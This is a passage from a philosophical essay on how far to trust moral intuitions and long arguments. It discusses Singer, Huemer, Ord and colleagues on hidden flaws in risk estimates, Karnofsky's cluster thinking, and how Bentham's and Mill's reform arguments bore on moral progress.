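The first two premises are empirical, and the third is a moral claim. Berker objects that the conclusion depends on the moral claim alone. If we already accept that the difference between pushing someone and throwing a switch is morally irrelevant, we can conclude without brain scans that the two stories deserve the same verdict. If we don't accept it, the scans give us no reason to, since they show only which areas of the brain are active. He thinks that debunkers who leave out the moral claim have to rely on a bad inference, such as inferring that a judgment is unreliable because it is emotional. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites James Woodward and John Allman, who defend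 emotional judgments as harmless short cuts.

Singer accepts that Greene's data alone cannot prove any moral view. Psychologists can still help by finding out which feature of a story people are responding to, since people are often wrong about this. Psychologists can do this just by changing one detail at a time and asking for verdicts, as Frances Kamm did informally with her two ponds.

Step 6 also goes further than step 4. If the difference between the verdicts is unjustified, one of them must change, but it doesn't have to be the verdict about pushing. In 2008 Thomson concluded that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. That too removes the conflict with the footbridge case.

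### Whether principles have better origins

Singer chooses between these two ways of being consistent by relying on the principle that five deaths are worse than one. He admits that this may be an intuition too, but he calls it a rational one, like the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's axiom that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. He argues that evolution can't explain this intuition, because natural selection favours people who care about their children, their group and those who return favours, not people who care equally about all strangers.

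That may be so, but beliefs have other causes. Singer himself suggests that many people condemn suicide and euthanasia because they grew up in societies shaped by Christianity. Christianity also teaches that everyone matters equally, so by the same reasoning it could be why Sidgwick's axiom appeals to us. If a religious origin discredits a belief about euthanasia, Singer needs to explain why it would not discredit the axiom. He could say that the axiom still seems true when we think about it carefully, but people who condemn euthanasia say the same about their belief.

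Huemer is more systematic, and suspects intuitions that promote survival and reproduction, are specific to one culture, or suit our own interests or feelings. Evolution also produced our eyes, but that is less reason to distrust them, because an animal that is right about where the predators are is more likely to survive, whereas having the right values benefits it only if they happen to help it reproduce.

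By these standards, intuitions about particular cases do badly, because people have strong feelings about such things as babies and bodies. Very abstract principles do better, since our ancestors had little use for them and few people get upset about them. Rules of middling generality, such as that adultery is wrong, do worst, because they are specific enough for culture and emotion to distort them and also general enough to have exceptions nobody has thought of. Huemer thinks we should reject most of traditional sexual morality for reasons like these. For example, Americans' attitudes to homosexuality and polygamy have differed so much from those of ancient Greece and imperial China that he doubts the American attitudes reflect anything but time and place.

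Abstract principles have a weakness too, because people judge them by the examples that come to mind. The principle that an effect would not have happened without its cause sounds right, but it fails when two gunmen fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him just before the other arrives. The first shot caused his death, but the second would have killed him anyway.

Huemer therefore puts most trust in "formal" principles, which restrict how judgments of good and bad fit together without implying that anything is good or bad. One is that "better than" is transitive. He thinks we see why these principles must be true and don't just generalize from examples. People drop a principle without protest when shown a counterexample like the two gunmen, but they call an apparent exception to transitivity a paradox.

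He uses another formal principle to question the common view that it can be wrong to harm one person even for the sake of a slightly greater benefit to another. Suppose you can do either, both or neither of these things:

| Action | Effect on Ann | Effect on Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First action | −1 | +2 |
| Second action | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

On the common view, each action could be wrong, because each harms one person to benefit the other. But doing both leaves Ann and Ben better off, so it hardly seems wrong. This conflicts with the principle that if two actions are each wrong, doing both is wrong.

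That principle has a counterexample too. Two drugs might each be poisonous alone but cure a patient when taken together. It seems wrong to give the first and wrong to give the second, but right to give both. Huemer also has a more careful version, on which doing both is wrong if the first action is wrong and the second is wrong *given that you do the first*. The drugs are not a counterexample to this version, because once the patient has taken the first, you should give the second. But the simpler version shows that even a formal principle can seem right only because nobody has thought of the exceptions yet.

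The careful version is still a problem for the common view about Ann and Ben unless defenders of that view can explain why the second action stops being wrong once you have done the first. They might say that nobody can complain about an exchange that leaves everyone better off. Huemer leaves open whether such replies succeed, and says only that if they fail, we may have to give up many firm judgments about cases.

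### Four tests for an intuition

Neither side trusts every intuition or rejects them all. Kelly gives weight only to considered judgments, and Singer needs at least one intuition about the value of lives. Both could accept these four tests, which apply to principles as well as to cases:

- *It survives rewording.* Many people's preferences in the disease problem fail this test.
- *Independent people share it.* Philosophers who learned the verdict about the fake barns from the same textbooks are not independent.
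- *No known bias predicts it.* The principle that one grain never makes a difference to a heap fails, because the persistence heuristic predicts it.
- *The people who have it understand the case.* The man with the coin fails, and so do most people who see three doors for the first time.

An intuition can pass all four tests and still be false. In 1900 the principle that every condition defines a set would probably have passed them, because nobody had yet thought of the condition that refutes it.

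People can also agree on the tests and disagree about the results, especially those of the third. Most people judge that Thomson's surgeon may not operate, and Singer could explain this by an evolved horror of violence at close quarters. Thomson could reply that people are horrified because the surgeon would be cutting up a man who has refused, and that the refusal matters. Singer can call the horror a bias only if he already has a view about whether the refusal matters.

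## How far to trust a long argument

A reader can have good reason to accept each premise of an argument and still have little reason to accept all of them together. Suppose an argument has ten premises, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an argument has twenty independent premises, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.36. A reader looking for the weak step will not find one, because no step is weaker than the others.

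Ten independent premises that each have a 0.95 chance of being true have about a 0.60 chance of all being true. That chance rises to 0.95 if the premises are either all true or all false, and falls to 0.50 if no two can be false together. Parfit's ten rounds of doubling the population are not independent, because they all rely on the same few principles. Someone who is sure of those principles should be nearly as sure of the tenth round as of the first, so multiplying ten separate doubts would make his argument look weaker than it is.

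### Mistakes nobody has noticed

So far the calculation assumes that the conclusion really follows from the premises. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a formula that allows for hidden mistakes as well. Write X for the claim and A for "the argument is sound":

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Take an argument that people in rich countries ought to give away half their income. It has ten premises like those above, and a 10 per cent chance of containing a mistake nobody has noticed, such as a word that changes its meaning halfway through. The chance that it is sound is then 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it is sound, its conclusion is certainly true. If it is not, the reader falls back on whatever other reasons she has, which let us say would give the conclusion a credence of 0.2. Her credence should be

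1 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46 ≈ 0.63.

If her other reasons supported a credence of 0.9, the answer would be 0.95. A conclusion can be true even if an argument for it fails. For example, Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was flawed, but its conclusion is true.

The formula doesn't give a way to estimate the chance that an argument is sound, and looking at the steps one by one is not enough. As a Moorean would point out, a valid argument can't be more likely to be sound than its conclusion is to be true, however good the steps look.

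Ord and colleagues were writing about catastrophes. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. No human argument is anywhere near reliable enough to justify putting a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. Yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once gave a figure that low for the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster.

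One chance in a thousand of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the figure would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers also never need retracting. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

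Ord and colleagues also describe a safety argument for an earlier American collider, which took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times that risk. The argument did contain a mistake. It treated the survival of the Earth and the stars we see as evidence that such collisions are harmless, but anyone able to consider the question must live on a planet that has survived, whether or not most planets do. The collider ran for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was lower than the original, so here too the conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed.

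Philosophers can hardly expect to do better than these physicists, who had well-tested theories and strong incentives to be careful. But while a long argument fails if any step fails, several separate arguments for the same claim can support it even if some of them fail. If three arguments are independent and each has a 60 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider works this way. Any black holes it produced should evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge. If they were stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that we can still see.

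The argument for distrusting arguments could itself be flawed, which may seem to undermine it. Ord and colleagues accept that it could be flawed and calculate the effect. If their argument has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the report's estimate of one in a billion stands, the 10 per cent chance that it is right still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### Being convinced as weak evidence

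A hidden mistake is more likely when the person making the argument is clever and wants to persuade. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander thinks most people are better off without this skill. When he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around near-collisions between planets, he found him obviously right. He then found the critics obviously right, and then the replies to the critics. Other eccentric historians convinced him just as easily of theories that contradicted Velikovsky's. He decided that finding an argument convincing in this field was no evidence that it was true, and went back to believing the professors.

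Bayes' theorem supports him. Suppose a skilled writer could convince you of 90 per cent of true claims about ancient history and 80 per cent of false ones. If your credence in a claim starts at 0.01, finding the writer's case convincing should raise it only to about 0.011. An expert who would be convinced of the same share of true claims but only 5 per cent of false ones should go from 0.01 to about 0.15, even though you may both feel equally convinced.

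Alexander does not recommend this policy to everyone or for every subject. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and he is glad that some people take strange arguments seriously, because somebody has to find the good ones. The policy also requires something reliable to fall back on. Archaeologists can check claims about the past by digging, but it is less obvious who could check an argument about whom the law should punish.

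### One chain or many rough considerations

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways to make a decision. In sequence thinking, you break the question into parts, make your best guess about each, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, you look at the question from several rough perspectives, see which decision each one supports, and limit how much weight any shaky perspective gets.

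He imagines choosing between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research towards colonizing space. A sequence thinker multiplies the tiny chance that the research matters by the enormous number of future lives at stake. She may then discount the result by 95 per cent for speculation and by 80 per cent for expert scepticism, and the space charity can still come out ahead. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity. He weighs it against the fact that the vaccine charity is the better organization, the experts' scepticism about space and the good record of charities like the vaccine one, and he chooses the vaccines.

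Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one badly wrong probability can ruin its conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson defended cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later, with ten conditions that he thought were each 50 to 80 per cent likely. At 80 per cent each, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent. If the true probability of one of them were 1 in 100,000, that chance would fall to about 1 in 750,000. Leaving out an unlikely condition would distort the estimate in the same way. Karnofsky also thinks the stranger an action is, the more solid the case for it should be. A drunk man who has just worked out that he ought to jump off a roof should stay where he is rather than recheck his reasoning, because he would be checking it with the same impaired judgment that produced it.

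In the comments, Robert Wiblin objects that a cluster thinker who has already given space the top score for importance would change nothing on learning that the universe is 10²² times larger than he thought. Nick Beckstead wants one uncertain reason, such as a possible nuclear meltdown, to be able to outweigh several certain but trivial ones, such as rudeness. They have a point, though the devil's offers of ever longer life at ever smaller odds show that giving huge stakes their full weight also has bizarre results. Karnofsky accepts that both methods only approximate ideal reasoning. He uses chains of reasoning to find and examine new ideas but relies on cluster thinking to make the final choice, and he thinks the world as a whole needs more chains of reasoning.

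Another weakness of cluster thinking is that its rough considerations, like Huemer's witnesses, add up only if they are independent. In a slave-owning society, the law, the clergy and the experts might all have supported slavery for the same bad reason.

### Hangings, wives and slaves

Jeremy Bentham, in *Offences Against One's Self* (written about 1785), argued that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. He could find no sufficient reason for such severity, though he wrote that he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find one. His main argument is short. Both partners are willing, so the act causes neither of them pain. Nobody else need fear it, since it involves only those who choose it. The only remaining danger is that others may copy it, but this is no reason to punish it because the act is harmless.

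Bentham then went through the usual arguments against sex between men. Montesquieu thought it weakened them. Bentham replied that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers, whom everyone considered tougher than modern ones. Voltaire thought it would end the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that Greece had been full of people, and that if a threat to population justified burning such men, monks ought to be roasted over a slow fire. He answered the charge that it robbed women of husbands by saying that the ancient writers who mention boys usually mention women much more.

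Bentham shared the disgust of his time, calling the practice an abomination and a "miserable taste". But on punishment, he followed his argument rather than his feelings.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill attacked the legal power of husbands over wives. Yet he granted that most people would need far better trained minds before they could safely give up principles they had grown up with at "the first argumentative attack which they are not capable of logically resisting". He even agreed to let custom decide against him unless he could show that the custom existed for reasons other than its merits.

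Mill thought a custom was good evidence if people had adopted it after trying the alternatives. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash bitter manioc, then leave the fibre for two days before baking it. Someone who skipped these steps because he saw no reason for them would slowly poison himself with cyanide. Mill argued that the rule of men over women had no such history. No society had compared it with equality, so the opinion in its favour "rests upon theory only". Men's rule began because men were stronger, and the law then confirmed it. It felt natural because it was familiar. Foreigners found it almost incredible that England had a queen, while the English were used to a queen but thought it unnatural for women to sit in Parliament.

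Mill also asked who was supposed to share the common opinion. Thousands of women had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and he thought many more had learned to keep quiet. The same question applies to any belief about slaves that "nearly everyone" is said to have held.

It would be convenient for friends of argument if all the arguments had been on the side of reform. Aristotle, in *Politics*, offered one for slavery:

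1. Wherever parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, as the soul rules the body.
2. Where the ruler is naturally superior, this is better for both, as tame animals are better off under human rule.
3. Some people are as inferior to others as the body is to the soul. They can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves, and their best use is bodily work.
4. So for these people slavery is both beneficial and right.

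The third step is false, and even if it were true, the argument would not justify the slavery that existed. Aristotle admitted that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men, and that war can enslave people who don't deserve it.

Aristotle's argument for slavery defended a commonly accepted institution against opponents who, he reports, said that it rested on force and was therefore unjust. A Greek who distrusted clever arguments and deferred to custom would have kept his slaves. Deferring to custom protects people from bad arguments only when the custom is better than the arguments.

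### Whether argument or experience changed people's minds

Bentham never published his essay. The scholar Louis Crompton published it in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalized sex between men in England and Wales. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* concludes that in this case progress in moral philosophy had nothing to do with progress in society.

Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that even well-publicized arguments did little against American slavery. Slave owners knew the Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would wish to be treated, but racism and self-interest kept them from applying it. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes reducing bias and trying out other ways of living as better ways to discover moral norms. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign against the slave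 trade in the late 1780s to the circumstances of the American Revolution and its aftermath. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in a book discussed in The New York Review of Books, credits new ideas of honour.

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. That seems right about how much reasoning contributes overall, but in the examples, reasoning and experience are hard to separate. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, points out that many Americans came to support same-sex marriage after learning that somebody they loved was gay. Affection made them willing to listen, and the arguments could then persuade them. Bentham's and Mill's arguments rely heavily on what had happened in Greece, Sparta and England.

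What an individual ought to believe is also a separate question from what persuades the public. Bentham's reasons were as good in 1785 as in 1967, and a reader who had seen the manuscript but deferred to common opinion would have been wrong that whole time. England went on hanging men for sodomy until 1835. Between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, according to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, European traders shipped around twelve million Africans across the Atlantic, and 10 to 15 per cent of them died on the voyage. No rule about what to believe would have stopped the trade by itself, since many of the people responsible were making money from it. But if everyone had waited for common opinion to change before changing their own, no one's reasoning could have changed it.

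Like the famous errors in mathematics, these examples are a one-sided sample. People remember Bentham and Mill because they now agree with them. They have mostly forgotten the ingenious arguments for terrible reforms that earlier generations rightly ignored, so the benefits of deferring to common sense are much harder to count than the harms. Some arguments for terrible reforms did succeed. Karnofsky mentions Marxist justifications for extremely damaging policies, which used one overriding goal to excuse nearly anything.

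### Believing a conclusion and acting on it

A member of Parliament in 1785 did not have to believe Bentham in order to stop the hangings. Suppose he gave the argument's conclusion a credence of only 0.3. If he suspended the penalty and Bentham was wrong, Parliament could restore it the following year. If he kept it and Bentham was right, men would die for nothing, and no later vote could bring them back. Let p be his credence, and suppose that wrongly keeping the penalty is 20 times as bad as wrongly suspending it. He should suspend it if

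p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1,

which is true whenever p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

By the same calculation, acting on a conclusion can require much more confidence than believing it. Suppose a reader thinks Michael Tooley was probably right to defend infanticide, but also thinks that killing a baby wrongly would be 20 times as bad as needlessly refraining. She should refrain unless she is more than 20/21, or about 95 per cent, confident that he was right, and most people would say that 20 is much too low. This is close to Karnofsky's view that the worse the means, the more solid the case for the end has to be. Someone who rejects all such weighing in ethics won't accept the numbers, but may well agree that we should be surer before doing something irreversible.

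These sums give no special treatment to doing nothing, because keeping a law or launching on schedule is also a choice. In January 1986 engineers warned that cold weather made it dangerous to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large trials to prove it, and NASA went ahead. The shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The risk was enough to justify a delay, even without certainty that the shuttle would be lost. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously.

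One worry is that anybody could then rule out any action by describing a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues consider the chance that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can suggest how it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The risk from cold rubber seals did not cancel out in this way, because the engineers could say how the seals would fail.

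A person can act on an argument to a limited extent instead of ignoring it or living by it. Karnofsky thinks that new ideas are usually flawed but often contain something important, so it makes sense to act on them in ways that test and improve them without risking too much. His example is promoting Peter Singer's case for giving to the poor while giving less than Singer's principle demands. That may be quite reasonable for a reader with a credence of 0.63 in Singer's conclusion, but someone who was wholly convinced and didn't want to part with the money would do the same.
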